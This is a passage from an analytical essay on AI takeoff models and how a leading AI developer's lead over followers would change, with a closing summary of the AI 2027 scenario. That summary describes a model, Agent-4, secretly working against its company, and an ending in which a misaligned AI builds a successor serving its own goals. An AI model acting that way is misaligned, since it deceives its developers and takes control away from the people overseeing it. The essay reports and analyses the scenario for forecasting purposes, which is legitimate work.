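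These handicaps would interact. Under the model's best-guess schedule of tasks, a follower with a quarter of the leader's effective compute could automate about 87% of tasks when the leader reached 100%. If the follower could use only its own AI for research, the CES formula implies that its researchers would be roughly 8 to 440 times as productive as without AI, depending on how much AI labour it could run. The 13% of tasks that still needed humans would limit the follower's progress, whereas only the supply of compute would limit the leader's.

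Epoch AI's code lets users copy a spreadsheet of inputs, change the values and run the model again, but running it once for the leader and once for the follower would not simulate a race. The follower would get all the leader's ideas without any effort if both runs included the whole world's software research, and none of them if its run included only its own research. Simulating a race would require a term for how much of the leader's research leaks to the follower, and the model has no input for this. The model also doesn't represent developers' incentives to invest, so a follower could not respond to falling behind by spending more.

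### Weak points in the equations

The 87% figure depends on how the code assigns compute requirements to tasks. It takes the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap down to 20%, and derives every other level from those two numbers. If u is the seventh root of the gap and T is the requirement for 100%, the code sets these values:

| Share of tasks | Effective compute required |
|---|---|
| 100% | T |
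| 50% | T/u^4 |
| 20% | T/u^7 |
| 5% | T/u^9.5 |

Oddly, this means that investors can wake up earlier when the hardest tasks turn out to be harder. Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while the requirement for 20% stays at 10^32. The gap is now 10^7, so u is larger, the requirement for 5% falls to about a twelfth of what it was, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

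The link makes some sense, because if the tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, the tasks below 20% may be too. But a user may have new information about only the hardest tasks. Takeoff in this example takes 11 years if the lower levels are tied to the 20% requirement instead, compared to 8.6 years with the original code. The same choice affects a simulated follower, because the follower's place on the schedule determines how much research its AI can do.

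Davidson also concludes that, for a given AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. A wider gap means that AI able to help with research arrives earlier and has longer to speed up progress. This follows from the equations when only the gap changes, but whatever makes takeoff slow might also affect other inputs. If the gap grows to 10^7, ρ for research falls from −0.5 to −1.25, and extra thinking time cannot replace training, then takeoff is slower and AGI comes later. Adding a follower to the model would raise the same difficulty, since a developer with less compute may also have less revenue and fewer researchers.

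The reviewer's objection to multiplying software by hardware bears more directly on leads. In the model, an algorithm that doubles efficiency does so for every developer, however much compute it has. But when researchers compared transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM, the advantage of transformers grew with scale. The LSTM compute needed to match a transformer rose with the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18. So if two developers use transformers and one has four times the compute of the other, matching the larger developer with LSTMs would take about 5.1 times as much compute as matching the smaller one. If later advances follow the same pattern, a smaller developer will gain less from a shared algorithm than a larger one. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* bases this on one change of architecture, although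 it cites another comparison of architectures with a similar result.

The reviewer also questioned the model's omission of deployment delays, since such delays would rule out a vertical asymptote for much the same reason as Ord's minimum generation times. Davidson accepts that the model ignores these delays, but expects them to be short in AI research and chip production because neither deals directly with customers. He gave about a 6% chance of a large, sudden jump in AI progress around the human level, while the reviewer thought a new technique could well produce one within the decade. Such a jump could put a developer ahead regardless of its compute share.

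Several other considerations would make the 2023 timelines longer:

- Training data could get worse as AI-written text spreads online, or copyright cases could remove some of it.
- More compute might not give 2020-style models reliable abstract reasoning.
- Automation might raise GDP less than the model implies, which would leave less money to reinvest.
- Researchers working in parallel might duplicate more of each other's work.
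- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips, perhaps for 20 months.

The argument about reasoning was about the language models of 2023, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile with reasoning being a lasting barrier. The effect of duplicated work depends on the model's other inputs. Changing the exponent on research effort from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by five years at the best-guess values, but by only two at the aggressive ones. Duplication also may not affect all the help AI gives, because an assistant that makes each researcher twice as fast does not double the number of people working on the same problems.

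A delay that affects everyone gives followers more calendar time to copy the leader, so most of these points weaken Davidson's case that takeoff would concentrate power. But losing Taiwan's chips would hurt some developers more than others, so it could widen or close a lead.

Nobody can test the whole model against a past takeoff, but the reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. A good match would support only the model's account of the frontier, because its output doesn't include followers' progress.

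### GATE

*GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, keeps the basic loop of automation and reinvestment. The main change is that a single "social planner" chooses how to divide output and compute to maximise the lifetime wellbeing of a representative household, whereas investment previously grew at rates fixed in advance.

The planner invests heavily before AI earns much, because it anticipates the gains from automation. Investment in compute can exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI advises against treating these figures as precise predictions. With the default inputs, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI development, which the developers call unrealistic.

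*GATE* does not distinguish between developers either. It has an optional setting in which the benefits of research spill over to competitors and the wider economy, which Epoch AI presents as one of the frictions that could affect investment. The model gives these competitors no compute, software or investment plans of their own, so it cannot show whether spillovers would let a follower catch up.

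## What do software intelligence explosion estimates imply for a lead?

The Full Takeoff Model covers the period leading up to full automation. Davidson and Houlden start near the end of that period, when AI can do all of one developer's AI research, and simulate the software progress that follows with compute held constant. As an illustration, they suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

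The simulation includes only one developer, but it gives a timeline for that developer's software progress, so it is fairly easy to add a follower on the same path three months later.

### Four inputs and one step

Software "doubles" in this model when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months. The user chooses four numbers:

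- The initial research speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to software research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The limits of software efficiency are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress.
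- The gain from parallel work, p, is how many times the pace of research doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. The range is 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

The computer then repeats one step:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling is faster than the last. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a fixed amount after every doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. They admit that this rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

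### A run with median inputs

At the median values, the limit is eleven years of AI progress away. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so eleven years of AI progress equals 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings.

The first doubling takes about eleven days, an eighth of three months. Returns then drop from 1.2 to 1.186, and the next doubling takes 3.4% less time. Doublings keep getting shorter until returns fall below 1, which happens after 15 doublings, a little under five months in. By then a doubling takes about eight and a half days. By the end of the first year, software has doubled 35 times and a doubling takes about two and a half weeks. After 19 months, software is halfway to the limit and a doubling takes six weeks.

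Thirty-five doublings equal nearly nine years of software progress at the earlier pace, or about 4.4 years of AI progress overall. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 model came three years after ChatGPT.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with the four ranges:

| Progress at the earlier pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
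| At least 3 years | about 60% of runs | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Any growth in compute during the explosion would add to this progress. The results barely change in a variant where the developer uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs. In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The share of runs with at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% in that variant, but Davidson and Houlden also assumed higher returns and more distant limits.

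### A follower three months behind

Suppose a follower has the same chips as the leader and the same software three months later. When the leader automates its research, the follower is one software doubling behind. That is worth only six weeks of overall progress at the earlier pace, since the two have equal compute. In the median run, the gap then changes as follows:

| Months after the leader automates its research | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Gap in years of progress |
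|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 35.5 | 28.9 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 0.2 |

At its widest, the gap from a three-month lead equals about 16 months of progress at the earlier pace. It then narrows without any copying by the trailing developer, because the leader slows down first. After two years, the gap is two and a half months of progress at that pace.

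The capability lead at month six is about 1,400-fold when measured in the model's units of parallel researchers, but only about 20-fold when measured in effective training compute.

The Monte Carlo results also imply gaps in progress between the leader and a follower three months behind. If the leader makes three years of progress in one year, it must make at least nine months of that progress in some three-month period, so the follower is at least nine months of progress behind at some point. Ten years of progress in one year gives a gap of at least two and a half years. If the ten years of progress take only four months, the gap reaches at least seven and a half years, and most of the leader's explosion is over by the time the follower automates its own research.

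These figures are based on the assumptions that both developers have the same compute, returns and limits, that nothing leaks from one to the other, and that neither stops for safety work or regulation. The follower is also assumed to automate its research exactly three months after the leader, although it might take longer if the leader's AI was already speeding up research before then.

Unequal compute puts a follower much further behind. In the model's equations, a developer with half the chips can run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. At the median values, it progresses from any given level at 0.66 times the speed the leader had at that level. If it also starts three months late, it is two years of progress behind at month twelve, compared with ten months if it had equal compute. It reaches the leader's one-year level about nine months after the leader does.

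### Which inputs matter

The next table repeats the calculation with one input at the end of its range and the others at their medians. Both results are in years of progress at the earlier pace.

| Input | Leader's progress in its fastest year | Widest gap to a follower three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| All at their medians | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
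| Returns of 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Returns of 3.6 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Limits 6 years away | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Limits 16 years away | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Gain from parallel work of 0.15 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Gain from parallel work of 0.6 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Returns matter most, followed by the initial speed-up. Doubling the speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, so a fixed delay puts the follower further behind. The distance to the limits has little effect at the median, because returns fall below 1 long before software reaches them. It matters much more when returns are high. With returns of 3.6, the leader makes all eleven years of possible progress within the year.

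That row is not believable as it stands. Software would double about every 20 minutes at its fastest, but a training run can take three months. The model lacks the kind of minimum generation time Ord argues for.

### Where the estimate of returns comes from

Since the result depends so much on returns, it is worth seeing how Davidson and Houlden arrived at 1.2. They started from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

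| Reason for the adjustment | Returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.4 |
| Better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

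Most of these steps are judgement calls, and the final figure is close enough to 1 that a small change in any of them could turn acceleration into deceleration. As a check, Davidson and Houlden counted only improvements in the cost of running AI and got returns between 1 and 2.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and adds a new estimate of 1.07. The plausible range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and the ranges for computer vision and chess both include 1.

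Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if returns stayed at their historical level. They averaged the estimates for three subfields of AI and assumed that training efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. A follower three months behind the leader would then be about 17 months behind, measured in software progress at the original pace. The gap is less than 30 months because the leader was still speeding up during those three months.

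All these estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly, which may make them too high for an explosion with fixed compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few algorithmic changes that help more at larger scales, and most software progress may come from better data. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that broke down a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depended on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. If only that remainder continued with fixed compute, returns would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

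The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, as Chan and colleagues point out. Researchers also have to guess how much labour went into past progress, for example by counting the researchers named on published papers. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that new experiments would help most.

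### Guesses about speed and limits

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests on slightly more evidence, but still not much. When five researchers were asked directly, their answers implied software progress about 10 times as fast. Their estimates of the separate sources of the speed-up implied 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

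The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP, while a human learns over a lifetime with about 10^24. They widen this gap of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six. They then estimate how much more efficient than a human brain a learner could be, by guessing a factor for each of several considerations and multiplying the factors. A person sees very little data compared with the number of connections in the brain, and much of it has nothing to do with AI research. The brain must also fit inside a skull, and its signals are slow.

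The paper puts one of these factors, fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, at "maybe 3-30X", but gives no reason why it could not be 300X or 3 million X. Together the factors total between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. The paper lowers the upper end of that range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might have been counted twice.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge all this under the heading "Garbage in, garbage out" and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The sensitivity table is somewhat reassuring about the middle of the distribution, where moving the limits hardly changes the gap. But the 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year depends directly on the guess about the limits, because a run can only make that much progress if the limits are at least that far away.

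### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

In Davidson and Houlden's formula, more AI labour can always speed up research, even with a fixed number of chips. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, a fixed number of chips limits how fast research can go, however much AI labour is added.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Davidson, calculates this ceiling from the CES formula for different values of ρ. A more negative ρ means a tighter bottleneck. A ceiling on speed is also a ceiling on the gap, so the last column converts it for a follower three months behind, counting software as half of overall progress:

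| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress | Widest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 3 months |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 6 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 4 years |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 13 years |
| 0 | no ceiling | set by the limits of software |

Epoch AI had argued that AI research might resemble American manufacturing, where ρ is about −0.4. The ceiling would then be about 6 times, and the gap could never exceed about nine months of progress. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments.

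A sceptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms do not let developers run more of them. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply over the previous ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. This is a good reply to the claim that near-frontier experiments were already the bottleneck, but a weaker one to the claim that they would become the bottleneck once AI labour was a thousand times as abundant. Davidson concludes that compute probably would not stop an explosion early on but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

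A few months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The more readily a company switches to the cheaper input, the higher the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits what the other can add.

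Whitfill and Wu's first version gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute would not be a hard bottleneck. In their second version, progress depends on the number of experiments at the scale of the company's largest training runs. The elasticity is then about zero, and extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. They show that with an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could start an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

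The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant in their data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute is priced. A different pricing method lowers it to 0.89, which is within the range Davidson considers likely.

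If compute were the bottleneck in AI research, better AI researchers would help the leader less, and each developer's pace would depend mainly on how much compute it had. A follower with older software but more compute could then catch up.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

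Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so each task gets less compute. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

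To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, which evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the system has a 50% success rate on it. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that humans still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1, while efficiency returns are only 1.07. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random, both returns are above 1 in 49% of draws, and efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80%. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

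These results conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson and Houlden start after AI has taken over all research tasks, when the capability condition has already been met. Only the efficiency condition remains. It holds in 56% of Tadepalli's draws, which is close to the chance of about 60% that Davidson and Houlden give for progress accelerating. Tadepalli's objection applies mainly to the period before full automation. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and it counts superhuman research judgement only as extra efficiency on a task that AI can already do.

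A follower three months behind, however, may well still be in that period. If it is on METR's trend, the share of its research that humans still have to do is about 1.9 times the leader's. Under Tadepalli's baseline values, and with equal numbers of human researchers, the follower could then do only about a fifth as much research as the leader if both had unlimited compute. A follower in this position could not make up for weaker AI by running more copies of it.

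### When a modest lead could become decisive

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that an explosion could erode checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government. They argue that these checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. In one of their examples, a state turns a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace. The prospect might tempt rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. Chan and colleagues do not simulate a follower or say how many months a modest lead is.

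The median run above gives this argument moderate support. A gap of 16 months of progress would be large in a field like cyberattack, where software can act immediately, but it would last less than a year. Chan and colleagues also mention reasons a lead might matter less. Capabilities may spread to others, and gains in areas that favour defence could make relations between states more stable. Superhuman AI might still have to wait for slow experiments and new supply chains before it produced new technologies. A government with badly designed regulatory powers could also affect leads by slowing every company except one it favoured.

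Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect the developer with the most chips and the best algorithms at the start to move fastest and reach advanced capabilities first. If the software explosion is large enough, they think power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. But they describe a bumpier scenario too, in which the software explosion fades after about three orders of magnitude. Further progress then depends on AI designing better chips, which takes many months to have an effect, and on robots building chip factories, which takes years.

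In the median run, a three-month software lead has mostly disappeared after two years, so it might be gone before the new factories open. The advantage would then shift to whoever could build fastest. Davidson and colleagues think the chip-design stage would give more influence to countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and that the factory stage could favour China and the Gulf states.

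## How does AI 2027 model the American leader and the Chinese follower?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story of an American company and a Chinese rival racing to build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's online version adds a side panel of figures and links to supplements that forecast compute, security, takeoff and other inputs. *AI 2027* names a leader and a follower and gives dates and numbers for both, unlike the Full Takeoff Model or Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

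### Six months behind, then two

The leader is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The top Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this gap with the one in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a month after OpenAI released the similar o1. They think the true gap then was wider than a month, because OpenAI probably had a model as good as R1 for some time before it released o1.

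In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research. Companies share ideas at first, and over the next year they pool their best researchers, data and chips in a collective led by DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

The table covers the race until September 2027. OpenBrain's compute shares before August come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which averages them over each model's training period. The other figures come from the story, and a dash means that neither source gives one.

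| Date | OpenBrain's share of world AI compute | DeepCent's share | OpenBrain's research speed-up | DeepCent's research speed-up | DeepCent's time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 9% | – | 1.5 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 6% | – | – | 6 months |
| January 2027 | 14% | – | 3 | – | – |
| March 2027 | 16% | – | 4 | – | – |
| June 2027 | 16% | – | 10 | – | – |
| August 2027 | 20% | 10% | 25 | 10 | 2 months |
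| September 2027 | – | – | 50 | – | 2 months |

DeepCent goes from six months behind OpenBrain to two, but the amount of research separating the companies grows. In the first half of 2026, OpenBrain's research moved about 1.5 times as fast as it would have with human researchers alone, so a six-month lead equaled roughly nine months of human-only work. In the two months before August 2027, that multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of human-only work.

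### Twice the compute

Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He forecasts that each year chips will become about 1.35 times as efficient and manufacturers will produce about 1.65 times as much chip area as the year before. He expects advanced packaging and fast memory to limit production, since AI chips use only a small part of the most advanced factories' capacity.

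He then divides the stock among companies, using their announced spending and his own judgement about which will have the revenue to keep buying. For this purpose, he assumes that OpenAI stays in the lead. Its share rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, although his summary gives 15% to 20%. In his forecast, the leader uses an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million.

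China's total share of world compute stays at around 13% in Dean's forecast, but the portion used to build general AI rises to 90% as the government centralises the work. This raises the Chinese effort from 2% or 3% of world compute to 12%. The leader has roughly twice as much compute as the Chinese effort at the start and 1.7 times as much at the end, so centralisation lets China keep pace with a company that is growing very quickly. The story uses slightly different figures for August 2027, with 20% for OpenBrain and 10% for DeepCent.

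The AI Futures Project regards this as generous to China. Its later post *Why America Wins* lists three assumptions that favour the follower: the United States keeps enforcing its chip sanctions badly, China centralises nearly all its compute while the United States centralises hardly any, and China finishes centralising within about a year. Relaxing any of them would widen the American lead in compute.

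DeepCent comes second mainly because it stole a model. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 gives Google 16% of world compute, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%, so at least one American rival has more than DeepCent. But in July 2027 the trailing American companies release models that only approach what OpenBrain had in January. Part of that six-month gap may be the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, but even allowing for that, DeepCent is much closer to OpenBrain than companies with similar or greater resources.

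### What the theft is worth

DeepCent benefits from leaks of both algorithmic secrets and model weights. Spies pass on algorithmic secrets throughout the story, and many of these are simple enough to explain in conversation. The weights are much harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a guarded server. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) rates the protection of secrets and weights separately, using an extended version of RAND's scale of security levels.

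In early 2026, OpenBrain can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. By the middle of the year, it has defences meant to stop insiders and the best criminal groups, but not a determined state. Chinese leaders believe they could steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that might be too well protected.

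In AI 2027, China waits for Agent-2 before stealing a model from OpenBrain, the American leader. Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Stealing Agent-1 a year earlier would have increased China's research speed by nearly 50%. The attackers use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy around 4% of the model from each, finishing in less than two hours.

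The theft also greatly reduces the compute DeepCent needs. By Dean's figures, OpenBrain has 14% of the world's compute and uses 36% of that to train Agent-2 for about a year, which is 5% of the world total. The DeepCent collective has about 6% of the world total in mid-2026, so training an equivalent model would have taken more than 80% of its chips for a year, even if it had known all of OpenBrain's methods.

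The theft gives DeepCent a model that was at the frontier in February, but DeepCent still has to get it running efficiently and then improve it with fewer chips than OpenBrain has. In August, DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, which the AI Futures Project attributes mainly to DeepCent's shortage of compute.

Numbers from the takeoff supplement allow a rough check of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers with a tenth of the compute for experiments would work 40% as fast. By the same rule, they would work 76% as fast with half the compute. A developer with half the chips can also run only half as many AI researchers. In the supplement, having 30 times as many researchers triples the pace, which implies that halving their number reduces it to 80%. Together, these effects give DeepCent about 61% of OpenBrain's speed from any given level of capability.

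If DeepCent caught up in February and then progressed at 61% of OpenBrain's speed, it would be a little over two months behind by August, which is close to the figure in the story. By October it would be about three months behind, but OpenBrain's executives still describe the gap as two months. The size of the gap is therefore plausible, but it does not grow in the story as DeepCent's compute handicap implies it should.

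Leakage has almost stopped by then. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres, so copying its next model, Agent-3, would take more than three months. By the time a thief finished, the stolen model would be older than DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain. In August, the American government catches the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain by wiretapping employees. The United States also tries to sabotage DeepCent with cyberattacks, but DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks, so the attacks do little damage.

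Each country then considers a drastic way to change the balance of compute. American officials draw up a plan to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of compute from 20% to 50%. Some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

### How the takeoff forecast works

The research speed-ups and milestones in the story resemble those in the takeoff supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into three steps. The first is from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. The second is to a superintelligent AI researcher, whose margin over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's margin over the median researcher at the company. The third is to superintelligence in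 every cognitive field.

For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would take with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. They then divide that time by a research speed-up that grows during the step:

| Step ends at | Human-only time | Speed-up at start and end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
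| Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the first step. With a constant speed-up of 5, four years of human work would take 0.8 years, and with a constant speed-up of 25 it would take 0.16 years. The simulation raises the speed-up exponentially between the two, so it is about 11 when half the work is done. The calendar time is then

(4 / 5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln(25/5) ≈ 0.4 years

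The median in the supplement is slightly lower because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case this step takes no time.

The four-year estimate is a judgement about what AI might still lack. AI might need only new training exercises in research skills, which might take human engineers two years to build. It might instead need exercises that use much more compute, or a scientific advance such as learning from less data. AI 2027 guesses about five years for either.

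The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that matching the company's median researcher takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that reaching the superhuman researcher takes five more. Those five years increase the total research done by half. The next step is twice as large by definition, so the total must grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34. They extend the rule to the last step and get 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They think the upper end is probably too high.

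The speed-ups rest on small surveys and guesswork. One method multiplied together the gains from the separate ways superhuman researchers could help and gave a speed-up of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods, based partly on surveys, gave 26 and 24. One survey asked eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best researcher rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the speed-ups fixed, so its results understate the uncertainty.

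These estimates imply returns to software research of about 4, far above the median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden use. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that measuring how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results misses gains that old algorithms could not achieve with any amount of compute. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This disagreement greatly affects the size of the predicted lead, because high returns produced by far the largest gaps in the earlier calculation with Davidson and Houlden's model.

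### Which of DeepCent's numbers came from a model?

AI 2027 does not simulate DeepCent's progress. The takeoff forecast covers only the leading project, and the compute supplement forecasts how many chips the follower has, not what it achieves with them. The writers chose the story's other figures for DeepCent, including the two-month gap and the tenfold research speed-up, as well as the success and date of the theft.

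| DeepCent's number | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12% of world compute | Forecast from chip supply, spending and judgement |
| Six months behind in mid-2026 | Assigned, with DeepSeek's R1 as a comparison |
| Theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 | Assigned, with support from the security forecast |
| Half of OpenBrain's pace in August 2027 | Assigned |
| Research speed-up of 10 in August 2027 | Assigned |
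| Two months behind from August 2027 | Assigned |

This fits what Lifland told AXRP, which is that the team used the compute forecast directly in the story, while the takeoff forecast mainly explained their reasoning. The team did much of the compute work early and could adjust the figures later without changing much else. If they had calculated DeepCent's time lag from its compute share, adjusting those figures would also have changed the plot.

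The timelines forecast had even less influence. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *AI 2027*, one of the writers said that they had mostly finished the story before METR published the time-horizon trend the forecast relies on.

The assigned speed-up of 10 is still consistent with the takeoff forecast. In the worked step above, two months before OpenBrain reaches a speed-up of 25, its speed-up is about 9. DeepCent's speed-up in August is therefore nearly the same as that of a copy of OpenBrain running two months late. But a copy with equal compute would stay two months behind, and DeepCent is supposed to be short of compute.

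The definition of the speed-up adds to the difficulty, because Kokotajlo and Lifland keep the figures comparable by measuring every company's AI against the human staff and compute they project for OpenBrain. The figures of 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain therefore compare how useful the two companies' AI systems would be in the same laboratory. DeepCent has half as many chips, so its actual pace should be less than 40% of OpenBrain's, yet the story puts it at half. The numbers are close enough for a story, but they should not be read as the output of a two-country model.

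### What two months buys

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The team wants to stop using it and return to Agent-3. An employee leaks the warning to the press, and the government sets up a committee with the company to decide what to do. The argument for continuing to use Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent or reach a treaty with China.

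The lead therefore limits how long OpenBrain can stop for safety work. DeepCent would need more than two months to catch up because it moves more slowly. At 61% of OpenBrain's speed from a given level, it would need a little over three months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two, and at half the speed it would need four.

In one ending, the committee decides to keep racing. As Lifland summarised it for AXRP, the misaligned AI builds a successor that serves its own goals, and both the company and the government come to rely on it. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down a little and switches to a safer way of building AI. The new systems turn out to be aligned, but there isn't enough time to be sure. The writers tried for a while to produce an ending that would still go well if alignment took longer than two or three months, but they struggled to find realistic geopolitics that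 would allow it.

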